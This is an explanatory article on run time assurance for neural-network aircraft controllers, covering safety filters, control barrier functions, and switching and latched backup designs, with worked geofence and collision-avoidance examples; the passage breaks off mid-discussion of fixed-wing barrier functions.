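# Run time assurance for neural-network flight control: filtering commands to respect geofences and avoid collisions

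## What is run time assurance, and why put it around a neural network that flies an aircraft?

Run time assurance (RTA) is a way of keeping a machine safe while it operates. A separate module monitors the machine's controller and intervenes when a command would violate a safety constraint. On an aircraft, the controller may be a human pilot, a conventional autopilot or a trained neural network. Typical constraints are a geofence, which is a boundary the aircraft must not cross, and a minimum separation from any nearby aircraft, called an intruder. A command that satisfies both goes through to the flight controls unchanged.

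Engineers use RTA when they cannot fully verify a controller before it flies, and neural networks are the obvious example. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes verification and certification as the largest barriers to using autonomous control in passenger aircraft and other systems where failure can kill.

### The network and its training

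A neural network controller takes in numbers that describe the aircraft's situation and puts out numbers that command it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the hazards of a hypothetical flight test nicknamed Have Leash, in which a network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a human pilot. The network receives position reports for both aircraft and puts out pitch, roll, speed and yaw commands. In other designs, the network might command a roll rate, a load factor (lift divided by weight, which a pilot feels as g) and a throttle setting, and leave a conventional inner loop to move the control surfaces.

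A neural network turns input into output using only arithmetic, in layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. These networks can be small. The trained part of the controller in *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026), which recovers a simulated F-18 from upsets, has two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units and produces its output in one pass through them. Even so, 32,768 weights connect those two layers, and an engineer cannot check an individual weight against a requirement such as "stay inside the fence".

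For flight control, reinforcement learning is the usual way to set a network's weights. The network flies a simulated aircraft. At each time step, it receives the current state and issues a command, and the simulator returns the next state and a reward that scores the result. Have Leash assumes proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that trains two networks together: an actor that chooses commands and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. Over thousands to millions of interactions, the algorithm adjusts the weights so that commands that led to more reward become more likely.

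For the formation task the designers count a success when the wingman stays close enough to a moving point beside the lead for long enough. They can also penalize undesirable habits such as loitering in the lead's jet wash, and end a training episode when the aircraft leaves its permitted flight envelope. All of this makes bad behavior costly in simulation, and therefore rare there. It does not exclude bad behavior in a situation that training never produced. (Whether to run the RTA module during training as well is a separate choice, with effects on what the network learns.)

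### Why testing does not settle the matter

Flying a trained network until everyone trusts it would take too long. In commercial aviation, an "extremely improbable" failure has a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. By a standard statistical rule, showing a rate that low with 95 percent confidence requires about three billion flight hours without a failure. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would need about 3,400 years to complete those hours, and the count would restart if the network were retrained.

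In the Have Leash analysis, Hobbs and colleagues give an even larger figure, hundreds of billions of hours for an autonomous control system. The figure comes from a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock of how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. It shows only the rough scale and is not an estimate for any aircraft, but the conclusion does not depend on it.

Mathematical proof, the other traditional way to assure a controller, is often unavailable for neural networks. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, discuss controllers in which a single network handles all the control without a model of the aircraft. Some performed acceptably even under strong disturbances, but researchers often could not soundly prove that the aircraft would remain stable. The paper also describes a program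 that NASA and Boeing ran on a modified F-15B from 1999 to 2009, which gives some idea of the surprises that can arise in flight tests. In the flights of 2006 to 2008, an adaptive network improved pitch control in the structural damage cases. Results were mixed with control surface faults, and the pilot and aircraft sometimes fell into a rolling oscillation. That network kept learning in flight, so these results apply only partly to a network that is trained beforehand and then frozen.

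### From desired command to safe command

RTA leaves the network unchanged and puts much simpler software between the network and the aircraft. One cycle of the Have Leash design runs as follows.

1. Sensors and data links report the state of the wingman, the lead and any other aircraft nearby.
2. The network computes a desired command from these reports.
3. The RTA module receives the desired command and the same reports, and checks whether the command satisfies the geofence and separation constraints.
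4. If it does, the safe command equals the desired command. If it does not, the module substitutes the closest command that does.
5. The flight controls carry out the safe command, the aircraft moves, and the cycle repeats at a fixed rate.

If a fault leaves the module unable to protect the aircraft, the module sends an error signal, and a selector switch gives control to a safety pilot on board. The pilot can also take over at any other time.

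Mathematically, the module is a function that takes the state x and the desired command u_des and outputs the command that the aircraft receives. It uses no information about the inside of the network. In the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues, the function's first aim is to keep the system safe, and its second is to stay as near to u_des as safety allows.

### The constraint set and the control invariant set

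Step 3 is harder than it looks, because a module that checked only whether the aircraft is currently in bounds would often act too late.

Each constraint is expressed as a function of the aircraft's state that is zero or positive while the aircraft complies. For a wingman that must stay at least 30 meters from its lead at the same altitude, the function is the distance between them in meters minus 30. The constraint set contains every state in which all these functions are zero or positive. In some of these states, a later violation is already unavoidable. For example, a wingman 31 meters from its lead still complies, but it may be closing too fast for any command to keep it from crossing the 30-meter limit.

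A turn toward a fence shows the same thing with numbers. Take an aircraft in level flight at 160 m/s (about 311 knots), heading straight at a geofence 1 km ahead, and suppose that it may bank to 60 degrees and no further. In a level turn the wing has to hold the aircraft up and pull it round at the same time, which fixes the radius of the turn:

R = V² / (g tan φ) = 160² / (9.81 × 1.73) ≈ 1,500 m

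Here V is the speed, g the acceleration of gravity and φ the bank angle. An aircraft flying straight at the fence needs one turn radius of room to turn parallel to it, and this one has 1,000 meters. Even if it could bank to 60 degrees instantly, it would cross the fence about seven seconds later, after turning about 42 degrees, and would still be moving outward at about 120 m/s. A real aircraft also takes time to roll, and it can travel up to another 160 meters toward the fence in each second of rolling. So although the aircraft is inside the constraint set, a level turn at that bank cannot keep it there.

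A steeper bank of 69 degrees raises the load factor from 2 to 2.8 and shrinks the radius to 1,000 meters, so the aircraft would just skim the fence if it could roll instantly. Slowing down also helps because the radius grows with the square of the speed. Whether a given state is lost therefore depends on the input limits, the bounds on what the controller can command.

Heading matters just as much. If χ is the angle between the flight path and the line of the fence, the room needed is R(1 − cos χ), which is 1,500 meters for a head-on approach but only about 200 meters for a shallow one at 30 degrees. Position alone is therefore a poor guide to danger. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) describes the aircraft by seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for speed. The commands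 in its model are forward acceleration, roll rate and pitch rate. One equation ties the rate of turn to the bank angle, which makes the model specific to airplanes, because an airplane has to roll before it can turn.

The RTA module needs a smaller set of states from which escape is always possible. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines such a set in two steps. A set is forward invariant under a particular controller if every flight that starts in the set stays in it for all later time. A set is control invariant if at least one controller within the input limits makes it forward invariant. The largest control invariant set inside the constraint set, which the tutorial calls the viability kernel, contains exactly the states from which the aircraft can still satisfy the constraints forever.

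In the fence example, with a single straight fence, constant speed and instant banking, an aircraft heading toward the fence is in a control invariant set if its distance to the fence is at least R(1 − cos χ). An aircraft on the edge of that set can bank away at 60 degrees and end up flying along the fence without crossing it. The example's starting state is outside the set, because the aircraft is 500 meters too close to the fence.

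In the tutorial's example of a car that approaches a wall and can brake, the car is safe, in suitable units, as long as the square of its speed is no more than twice its distance from the wall. The car can stop, and it stays safe while at rest. A fixed-wing aircraft must keep moving to stay in the air, so its safe condition has to be a motion, such as a loiter circle that it can fly indefinitely. At 160 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, that circle is 3 km across, and all of it must fit inside the geofence and clear of traffic. Formulas as simple as the car's are rare. With more variables and firm input limits, finding the largest safe set means solving a partial differential equation, and Singletary and colleagues point out that this takes too much computation for systems with many state variables. Much of the research on RTA looks for smaller safe sets that are practical to compute.

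### Why the guarantee holds whatever the network does

The simplest algorithm in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues shows how the guarantee follows from a control invariant set. The designers choose a backup maneuver, which is preset and returns the aircraft to a known safe condition, and a set of states that the aircraft never leaves while flying that maneuver. At each time step, the module uses a model of the aircraft to predict the state that the desired command would produce. If that state is in the set, the module passes the command. Otherwise, it flies the backup maneuver for that step, which also keeps the aircraft in the set. An aircraft that starts in the set therefore remains in it after every step.

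The safety argument holds whether the desired command comes from an excellent network, a badly trained one or a random number generator. This is the main attraction of RTA for learned controllers. The safety case does not get harder as the network grows, and engineers do not have to redo it after retraining. They have to verify the RTA module instead, which is far less work because the module does not have to accomplish the mission.

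What the argument does assume is considerable:

- The aircraft must start inside the set. The Have Leash team found that they needed a check, before the network takes control, that the wingman is far enough from the fence and the lead for a violation to be preventable at all.
- The aircraft must respond as the model predicts. Real systems deviate from their models, and the tutorial is blunt that a significant deviation invalidates a guarantee derived from the model.
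- The reported state must be accurate and must arrive in time.

Drone research gives reason for caution on the last of these. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compared two ways of protecting small drones, kept apart by a trained network, when satellite navigation degrades. Filtering the network's commands brought no measurable gain in safety. Correcting the network's inputs to reflect the worst plausible positions cut near midair collisions by 90 percent. Both methods used the same worst-case estimate, so poor estimation does not explain the difference. The paper attributes it to the filter looking only one step ahead and overriding avoidance maneuvers that the network had learned to carry out over many steps. The study tested only one set of drones and one hand-made filter, but its result is evidence against the idea that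 a filter can only add to the safety a network already provides. The tutorial presents RTA as a way to increase confidence in a controller, not as a substitute for having some confidence in it already.

### Filtering, switching and latched designs

RTA designs differ in what they do when a desired command fails the check. Hobbs and colleagues sort them into three types in the Have Leash analysis.

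A filtering RTA module, called a safety filter, changes the desired command just enough to keep it safe. Molnar and colleagues tested one in simulation. It takes the acceleration, roll rate and pitch rate that an ordinary flight controller commands and finds the nearest combination that satisfies a single safety condition covering both an intruder and a geofence. Near a geofence, the aircraft might bank more but still follow most of its intended path.

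Switching designs replace the command altogether. The X-62A VISTA, an F-16 the US Air Force modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft, and a Learjet that the Air Force's test pilot school uses under contract both have this kind of protection system. Each system monitors quantities such as angle of attack, sideslip, airspeed and load factor. When an experimental controller exceeds a limit, the system cuts it off and the aircraft reverts to its normal handling under the safety pilot. Other switching designs use a preset maneuver as the backup, after which the original controller resumes.

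Latched designs keep the backup in control until a release condition is met. The standard example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16, which rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and holds that maneuver until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground. Without a latch, a switching module returns control as soon as the danger condition clears. If the original controller then steers straight back toward the boundary, control can switch rapidly between the two. Engineers call this chatter, and it wears out actuators. The tutorial treats latching as an optional property of a switching design.

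If a network is in the middle of a formation maneuver, switching to a backup maneuver interrupts the task, while a small correction may leave it intact. But the usual filters for making such corrections need the derivatives of the safety functions and more onboard computing power, and older aircraft may have little to spare. A fixed backup maneuver is also easier for a pilot to recognize and trust.

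### From Simplex to safety filters

The idea of switching between controllers entered control software in the 1990s through the Simplex architecture. Simplex pairs a complex controller that has not been fully verified with a simpler one that has. A monitor checks for an approaching safety violation, and decision logic selects which controller drives the machine. Most later RTA systems keep this division between a part designed for performance and a part that engineers can verify.

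Safety filters came out of control theory. In 2016 Ames, Xu, Grizzle and Tabuada published a method that finds a safe command by solving a quadratic program, a type of optimization problem that a computer can solve fast enough to repeat at every control step. The method's safety condition uses a control barrier function. This function of the system's state is nonnegative where the system is safe, and some command can always keep its rate of change above a set bound. Ames and Hobbs co-wrote the fixed-wing study with Molnar and others, and Ames and Molnar both worked on *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. A fairly small circle of researchers has produced much of the aircraft work, so agreement between their papers is not fully independent evidence.

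The system in that last paper, Guardrails, combines the two traditions. It blends the desired command with a backup maneuver without solving an optimization problem. The backup's share of the blend ranges from 0, where the desired command passes unchanged, to 1, where the backup takes over. Singletary and colleagues present it as a supervisor for both human pilots and AI controllers, but when they flew it on the X-62A, a human pilot supplied the desired commands.

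*Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) places a filter after a controller that reinforcement learning adapts to the aircraft. The filter changes the control input only when the aircraft would otherwise exceed its limits on roll or pitch angle. At those times, staying within the limits takes priority over tracking the commanded path accurately.

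## How does the filter find the closest safe command?

The standard safety filter in this research is the active set invariance filter (ASIF). At each control step, an inequality called the barrier condition determines which commands are permitted, and the filter finds the permitted command closest to the desired one.

### The barrier condition

The filter needs a model of how commands move the aircraft. With x for the state and u for the command, the model has the form

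ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. The drift f(x) is how the state changes when every command is zero. For example, an aircraft that is already banked keeps turning. The matrix g(x) gives the effect of each command. Engineers call this kind of model control-affine because, in any given state, the effect of a command is proportional to its size. The fixed-wing model of Molnar and colleagues has this form.

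Now take a function h(x) that is zero or positive inside a safe set and negative outside it. As the aircraft moves, h changes at the rate

ḣ(x, u) = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u

where ∇h is the gradient, the list of slopes of h along each state variable. The first term is the change that happens anyway, and the second is the part that the command can influence.

To leave the safe set, the aircraft has to cross the boundary, where h = 0. By Nagumo's theorem, under mild smoothness conditions, the aircraft stays in the set if and only if ḣ ≥ 0 at every boundary state. This requirement, called Nagumo's condition, is weak as a filter rule because it leaves the command completely free until the aircraft is exactly on the boundary, and then abruptly restricts it. The boundary also has no volume, as Hobbs and colleagues note in their tutorial. A computer that reads the state at intervals would therefore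 almost never find the aircraft on it.

The remedy is a condition that applies everywhere in the set and tightens as the boundary approaches:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

This is the barrier condition. The function α is continuous and strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. Far inside the set, α(h) is large, so h may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary the condition becomes Nagumo's. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh with a constant γ. Then h can never fall faster than an exponential decay:

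h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt)

With γ = 0.1 per second, the aircraft may use up about a tenth of its remaining margin each second, so at least 37 percent is left after ten seconds. The margin can shrink but never reaches zero. If a gust pushes the aircraft out of the set, h becomes negative and the right-hand side of the barrier condition becomes positive, so only commands that increase h satisfy the condition.

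This method requires every state in the set to have at least one command that satisfies the condition. Only then is h a control barrier function (CBF), and not every plausible h qualifies. According to the tutorial, a suitable α always exists if the set is control invariant. The harder problem is finding a large control invariant set.

### Permitted commands form a half-space

In any given state, f, g, h and the gradient of h have known values. The command u is the only unknown in the barrier condition, and it enters linearly. With a single command, such as acceleration, the condition sets an upper or lower limit. With two commands, it permits everything on one side of a straight line in the plane of possible commands. With the three commands of the fixed-wing model, the permitted commands fill the half-space on one side of a flat plane. This plane moves as the state changes but stays flat.

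This is the reason for insisting on a control-affine model. The aircraft's motion can be strongly nonlinear, and the safe set can have a complicated shape, yet the set of permitted commands stays simple. The filter then solves

minimize ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The filter minimizes a quadratic function of u subject to a linear constraint, so it is solving a quadratic program. With one constraint, a few lines of algebra give the solution without a numerical search.

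Write w = u − u_des for the correction. Let m = ḣ(x, u_des) + α(h(x)) be the amount by which the desired command satisfies the condition, and let b = ∇h(x)·g(x), which lists how strongly each command raises h. The condition becomes

m + b·w ≥ 0

If m is zero or positive, the desired command already satisfies the condition. The smallest correction is then no correction, and the command passes through. If m is negative, the correction has to supply the shortfall, so b·w must be at least −m. The product b·w is never larger than the length of b times the length of w, and it reaches that value only when w points the same way as b. The shortest sufficient correction therefore points along b and has length −m/‖b‖. Both cases fit in one formula:

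u_safe = u_des + max(0, −m/‖b‖²) b

Geometrically, the filter projects the desired command perpendicularly onto the edge of the permitted half-space. When b is zero, no command can affect h at that instant, and the formula would divide by zero. The definition of a CBF requires the condition to hold in such states whatever the command is, so the filter makes no correction. Molnar and colleagues count the explicit formula among the main advantages of CBFs because a flight computer can evaluate it quickly.

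### Braking before a fence

As an example of the formula, suppose a point mass is approaching a fence at a closing speed of v = 100 m/s. Let d be its distance to the fence and u its acceleration toward the fence, so u is negative during braking.

The obvious barrier, h = d, does not work. Its rate of change is −v, in which u does not appear, so the barrier condition would place no limit on the command. Acceleration changes the speed first and the distance only afterward. A barrier that includes the speed solves the problem:

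h = d − v/γ, with γ = 0.1 per second

Keeping h at or above zero means keeping the closing speed at or below a tenth of the distance per second: 100 m/s at 1,000 meters, 10 m/s at 100 meters. Since d falls at the rate v, and v changes at the rate u, the barrier changes at the rate ḣ = −v − u/γ. With α(h) = γh, the barrier condition is

−v − u/γ ≥ −γd + v

which rearranges to

u ≤ γ²d − 2γv

At 100 m/s the limit on acceleration is 0.01d − 20, so the filter permits a desired acceleration of zero as long as d is at least 2v/γ, or 2,000 meters. Suppose the filter turns on when the point mass is 1,500 meters from the fence and closing at 100 m/s. The limit there is 15 − 20 = −5 m/s², so the filter replaces a desired acceleration of zero with −5 m/s². A desired acceleration of −8 m/s² would pass unchanged, because it brakes harder than the limit requires.

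If the filter has been on all along and the desired acceleration stays at zero, the approach is gentler. Braking begins imperceptibly 2,000 meters from the fence and peaks at about 3.7 m/s² ten seconds later, when the point mass is 1,100 meters away and has slowed to 74 m/s. The braking then fades. A minute after the first intervention, the point mass is 20 meters from the fence and moving at less than 2 m/s. It keeps getting closer but never reaches the fence.

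Slowing to 2 m/s is sensible for a car or a hovering drone, but an airplane can't stay in the air at anywhere near that speed. The filter doesn't account for this because its model leaves out the speed an airplane needs to fly. When Molnar and colleagues used this kind of barrier in a simulated approach to a vertical geofence, the filter slowed the airplane to a stop in front of the fence, so an airplane needs a barrier that makes it turn instead.

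### How early the filter acts

In the braking example, the constant γ sets both the safe closing speed and the rate at which the margin may shrink. The results below use the same equations with other values of γ, a closing speed of 100 m/s and a desired acceleration of zero.

| γ (per second) | Distance at which braking begins | Peak braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4,000 m | 1.8 m/s² |
| 0.1 | 2,000 m | 3.7 m/s² |
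| 0.2 | 1,000 m | 7.4 m/s² |

Doubling γ halves the distance and doubles the peak. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues describes this as a common trade-off in choosing α, between a gradual response that starts well inside the safe set and an abrupt one close to its edge. With a small γ, interventions are smooth but start while the aircraft is still far from danger, which is a nuisance if the mission requires flying near the fence. With a large γ, the filter leaves the network's commands unchanged for longer but then needs strong control, which the aircraft may not have.

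The choice of barrier matters as much as the choice of α. The tutorial's example of a car that can brake uses a barrier built from the stopping distance. In the units used here, with a maximum braking of 10 m/s², that barrier is h = d − v²/20. At 100 m/s, its safe set extends to within 500 meters of the fence, compared with 1,000 meters for the linear barrier. With γ still at 0.1, the filter first acts at 1,500 meters instead of 2,000. At 1,500 meters and 100 m/s, the filter with the linear barrier commands braking at 5 m/s², while the filter with the stopping-distance barrier does nothing. Both keep the point mass from crossing the fence.

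Papers often describe these filters as minimally invasive, which is true once the barrier and α are fixed. Even then, the filter may intervene when a violation could still be avoided without it.

### What "closest" means

With one command, "closest" has only one possible meaning. With several, it depends on how the designer measures distance.

Suppose an aircraft's command has two components, u₁ and u₂, the barrier condition in some state is u₁ + u₂ ≥ 2, and the desired command is (0, 0). Commands on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2 are just safe enough. If both components count equally, the closest point on the line is (1, 1). If the designer multiplies the squared change in u₁ by 1 and the squared change in u₂ by 9, the closest point is (1.8, 0.2), where the weighted sum of squared changes is 3.6, compared with 10 at (1, 1). Changing only the weights therefore makes the aircraft fly a different maneuver.

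Adding weights q₁, q₂ and so on changes the closed-form solution only slightly. The correction to each command becomes proportional to bᵢ/qᵢ, its power to raise h divided by its weight. The filter therefore mostly adjusts commands that have a strong effect on h and to which the designer has given low weights.

An aircraft filter needs weights because its commands have different units. Adding the square of an acceleration in m/s² to the square of a roll rate in radians per second gives a number with no physical meaning, and without explicit weights, the choice of units determines how much each command counts. In their simulations, Molnar and colleagues used weights that treat a change of 6 m/s² in acceleration as equal to a change of 0.6 radians per second (about 34 degrees per second) in roll rate or 0.1 radians per second (about 6 degrees per second) in pitch rate. These weights are a design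 choice, since no theorem determines how to weigh roll against thrust.

The weights don't affect the safety proof, because every command in the permitted half-space satisfies the barrier condition. *Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats squared distance as the standard objective but allows others, including ones that depend on the state. A designer could, for instance, penalize braking heavily at low speed and lightly at high speed. The filter's output still varies continuously with the state if the objective is continuous in the state and strictly convex in the command, so that it has a single minimum.

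### Closest at each instant

The filter minimizes the current correction using only the current state and command. This makes the calculation easy, but the filter cannot account for what the network will command next. Even if the network will command a turn away from the fence three seconds later, the filter in the braking example still starts to brake at 2,000 meters. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that most CBF-based controllers do not preview the future trajectory, and that methods that do may perform better.

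Making the smallest possible correction at each step can also add up to more correction than necessary. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by adding up the squared corrections over a whole flight, and looked for a filter that reduces the total. Their filter works in discrete time, where the barrier condition requires h at the next step to be at least (1 − γ) times its present value.

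A neural network, trained before the flight, estimates how much more correction will be needed from any given state, assuming the best possible sequence of permitted commands. In flight, the filter penalizes a candidate command if the correction made now, plus the resulting change in the estimated future correction, exceeds a set tolerance. The filter may therefore accept a larger correction now to avoid bigger ones later, and it may correct a command that already satisfies the barrier condition.

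The barrier condition remains a hard constraint that the penalty cannot loosen. A badly trained estimate therefore causes unnecessary corrections but does not invalidate the safety proof for the model.

In simulation, a simplified quadrotor flew past two spherical obstacles from 100 starting points not used in training. The mean total correction was about 50 percent lower than with the ordinary filter, and three independently trained networks gave consistent results. The filter also needed less computing in flight than the predictive filter the researchers tested, which optimizes a sequence of future commands at every step.

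It is unclear how much of the saving would carry over to an airplane, because the simulated quadrotor follows its thrust commands perfectly and can stop in midair. The estimate is also specific to one fixed controller, here a simple one that steers toward a goal. Engineers who retrained a flight network would have to retrain the estimate to keep the benefit, which would make the filter less independent of the network. Autenrieb and colleagues mention a more modest alternative by Lin and Xu, also from 2026, which derives the filter's weights from a learned measure of how each command affects the task and does not change permitted commands.

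None of these filters minimizes harm to the mission as a person would understand it. The standard filter treats a small change in roll rate as a smaller correction than a large change in throttle, even when the roll change might ruin a formation rejoin and the throttle change, made on a straight leg, might do no harm.

### The smoothed filter

The closed-form solution contains a max function, so the safe command's rate of change jumps at the point where the filter starts to act, although the command itself stays continuous. This matters when other software has to differentiate the filter's output, as in some methods for building barriers for turning aircraft.

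Cohen, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Smooth Safety Filters via the Implicit Function Theorem*, worked out which smooth formulas can take the place of the max function without losing safety. One that Molnar and colleagues use on aircraft is easy to state in terms of z = −m/‖b‖, the length of correction that the exact filter would need. The exact filter makes a correction of length max(0, z). The smoothed filter makes one of length

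(1/ν) ln(1 + e^(νz))

where the constant ν sets how sharp the bend is. For large positive z, this is almost exactly z. For large negative z, where the desired command is comfortably safe, it is almost zero. But an exponential is never exactly zero, so the logarithm is always positive, and the filter always changes the command a little. The only exceptions are states in which no command affects h.

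The corrections compare as follows in the braking example with ν = 1, a desired acceleration of zero and a closing speed of 100 m/s.

| Distance to fence | Exact filter | Smoothed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 m | 0 | −0.007 m/s² |
| 2,000 m | 0 | −0.69 m/s² |
| 1,500 m | −5 m/s² | −5.007 m/s² |

The smoothed correction is always slightly larger than the exact one, so the barrier condition still holds. The difference is greatest where the exact filter is about to act, and it shrinks toward zero as ν increases.

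Smoothing may have a negligible effect on the aircraft, but it makes interventions harder to define. With the exact filter, an engineer can tell from a flight log whether the filter intervened by checking whether the safe command equals the desired one. The smoothed filter's command almost never equals the desired one, so someone has to choose how large a difference counts as an intervention.

Some smooth formulas interfere far more. Sontag's well-known formula, which control theorists borrowed from the problem of stabilizing a system, overrides commands even where safety does not require it. Cohen and colleagues found that it stays too invasive however finely it is tuned. This is because its correction approaches twice the necessary amount as the smoothing shrinks. Half of that correction approaches the exact filter's and is still safe.

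Correcting a command more than the model requires can help when the model is imperfect. In a simulation by Cohen and colleagues, a Segway had to stop before a wall. A filter designed for a much simpler model computed a safe velocity, and an ordinary controller tracked it. When the controller was too sluggish, the Segway broke the safety limit with both the exact filter, which picks the closest safe command, and the least conservative smooth filter. The more conservative smooth filters kept it safe. When the controller was too aggressive, it became unstable while tracking the exact filter's kinked output, and the Segway again broke the limit. With the smooth output, the Segway oscillated but stayed safe.

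### Several constraints at once

An aircraft usually has more than one thing to avoid. In the filter that Hobbs and colleagues propose for the Have Leash wingman, each geofence and separation constraint has its own barrier function and adds an inequality to the quadratic program. Each inequality permits a half-space of commands, and the safe command must lie where all the half-spaces overlap.

With more than one constraint, the closed-form solution no longer applies in general, because correcting for one constraint can break another. For example, suppose the command must satisfy both u₁ + u₂ ≥ 2, as before, and u₁ ≤ 0.5, with equal weights and a desired command of (0, 0). Projecting onto the first boundary gives (1, 1), which breaks the second condition. Cutting u₁ back to 0.5 gives (0.5, 1), which breaks the first. The closest command that satisfies both is (0.5, 1.5), and finding it requires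 handling the two conditions together. Numerical solvers do this reliably and find a permitted command whenever one exists.

Sometimes no safe command exists. If we also require that u₂ not exceed 1, the two commands can add up to at most 1.5, and no pair satisfies all three conditions. Barriers that are each valid alone can still conflict with one another. For this reason, *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) requires mathematical evidence that the barrier functions are "co-solvable as a group". The paper studies how to certify a neural network controller with this kind of filter under US military airworthiness criteria.

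*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) derives the exact conditions under which the program can be solved when the dynamics and safety functions are linear. It also identifies the weights for which the filter can solve the program simply by clipping each component of the command to its own permitted range. In this linear setting, the weights therefore determine how hard the program is to solve as well as which maneuver the filter selects. The fixed-wing model is not linear, so these results do not apply to it directly.

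Molnar and colleagues avoid the larger program by merging all the barriers into one before the filter uses them. The natural way to merge them would be to take the smallest barrier value at each moment, since the aircraft is safe exactly when the smallest is zero or positive. But the minimum has a kink wherever one barrier takes over from another, so they use a smooth approximation:

h = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κh₁) + e^(−κh₂) + … + e^(−κh_N))

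This value never exceeds the true minimum, so if it stays at or above zero, every individual barrier does too. Its rate of change is a weighted average of the individual rates, with the most weight on the constraint closest to violation. Combining the barriers into one lets the filter use the closed-form solution again, however many fences and intruders there are.

Merging the constraints rules out some airspace that they would allow separately, because the merged value can lie below the true minimum by as much as ln(N)/κ, where N is the number of constraints. In the simulations with one intruder and two fence planes, κ was 0.007 per meter, so the gap could reach about 157 meters. The separate buffers were only 30 meters around the intruder and 15 meters at the fences. A larger κ narrows the gap but makes the transition between constraints sharper.

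Merging also does not remove conflicts. If avoiding the intruder requires a left turn and the fence requires a right turn, the combined function may not be a CBF. Molnar and colleagues consider it an open problem to find general conditions under which it remains one.

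## Which barrier makes a fixed-wing aircraft turn away?

A safety filter can correct only the commands that appear in its barrier condition. When an airplane approaches a geofence, the most important command is the roll rate, but the most natural barriers leave it out. Molnar and colleagues designed and simulated three filters for the same aircraft model, each with a different barrier. Two turned the aircraft away from a geofence, and the third commanded it to stop in midair.

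### From roll rate to position

The model tracks position, roll angle φ, pitch angle θ, heading ψ and speed V. The commands are forward acceleration A, roll rate P and pitch rate Q. The aircraft always moves in the direction of its nose, so its velocity toward north, east and down is

v = (V cos θ cos ψ, V cos θ sin ψ, −V sin θ)

The speed changes at the rate A. The angles follow the standard equations for a rotating body:

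φ̇ = P + (Q sin φ + ω cos φ) tan θ

θ̇ = Q cos φ − ω sin φ

ψ̇ = (Q sin φ + ω cos φ) / cos θ

Here ω is the yaw rate, the rotation about the axis that runs through the aircraft from top to bottom. It is not a command. The aircraft's attitude and speed determine it:

ω = (g/V) sin φ cos θ

This equation relates turning to banking. It assumes that the aircraft never slips sideways, so only gravity accelerates it along the line of its wings. In a level turn, the equations reduce to ψ̇ = (g/V) tan φ, which matches the turn radius in the earlier fence example. At 160 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, the heading changes by about 6 degrees per second, and the pilot or controller must keep pitching the nose at about 5 degrees per second to stay level.

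The model sets the angle of attack to zero, which in effect assumes that the wing always produces exactly the lift the motion requires. The modeled aircraft therefore cannot stall and has no minimum speed. It also reaches the commanded rotation rates instantly. Molnar and colleagues accept these simplifications as an approximation of the aircraft's overall motion.

Of the three commands, acceleration and pitch rate change the velocity directly, so they appear in the second derivative of position. Roll rate changes the bank angle, which changes the yaw rate, which then changes the velocity, so roll rate first appears in the third derivative.

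### Distance to an intruder and to a fence

For an intruder at position r₁, the safety function is the distance between the two aircraft minus a radius:

h = ‖r − r₁‖ − ρ

The radius ρ covers the size of both aircraft and any buffer the designer wants. For a flat fence, the function is the distance from the fence minus a buffer:

h = n·(r − r_f) − ρ

Here r_f is any point on the fence, and n is the unit vector perpendicular to the fence, pointing into the permitted airspace. For a fence, h changes at the rate n·v. For an intruder, it changes at the rate at which the two aircraft separate, which depends on both velocities.

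Neither rate contains a command, the same problem h = d had in the braking example. Adding the speed to the barrier solved it there. For an airplane, adding the velocity brings two of the three commands into the barrier's rate, but not the third, the roll rate.

### The extended barrier

The extended barrier adds the rate of change to the original function:

h_e = h + ḣ/γ_p

In the simulations, γ_p is 0.1 per second, so h_e is the margin the aircraft would have in ten seconds if the margin kept changing at its present rate. If h and h_e are both nonnegative at the start, keeping h_e nonnegative enforces the barrier condition on h, so h never becomes negative.

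For a fence, h_e changes at the rate n·v + n·a/γ_p, where a is the aircraft's acceleration. Its components are A along the nose, VQ perpendicular to the wings, and Vω along the wings. The filter can change A and Q immediately, but not ω, which depends on the current bank angle. The roll rate P does not appear in the expression, so the filter never corrects it.

In the first simulation, the aircraft flew east at 161 m/s (about 314 knots). The intruder started 3,048 meters to the right, matched the aircraft's eastward speed and closed from the side at 122 m/s, so the two would have collided after 25 seconds. With the extended barrier, the aircraft accelerated, pitched up and climbed out of the way without turning, then returned to its course.

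The simulated aircraft presumably escaped because it departed slightly from the geometry that Molnar and colleagues list, in which the intruder stays exactly abeam of the aircraft's original course. In that geometry, accelerating moves the aircraft along its course, and pulling up with the wings level moves it vertically. Both directions are perpendicular to the line between the two aircraft, so neither command changes the closing speed at that instant. On this exact course, the barrier condition starts to fail about 20 seconds before the collision and no command can restore it, so the extended barrier is strictly not a CBF in those states. Even a tiny departure from the exact geometry gives the two commands some effect.

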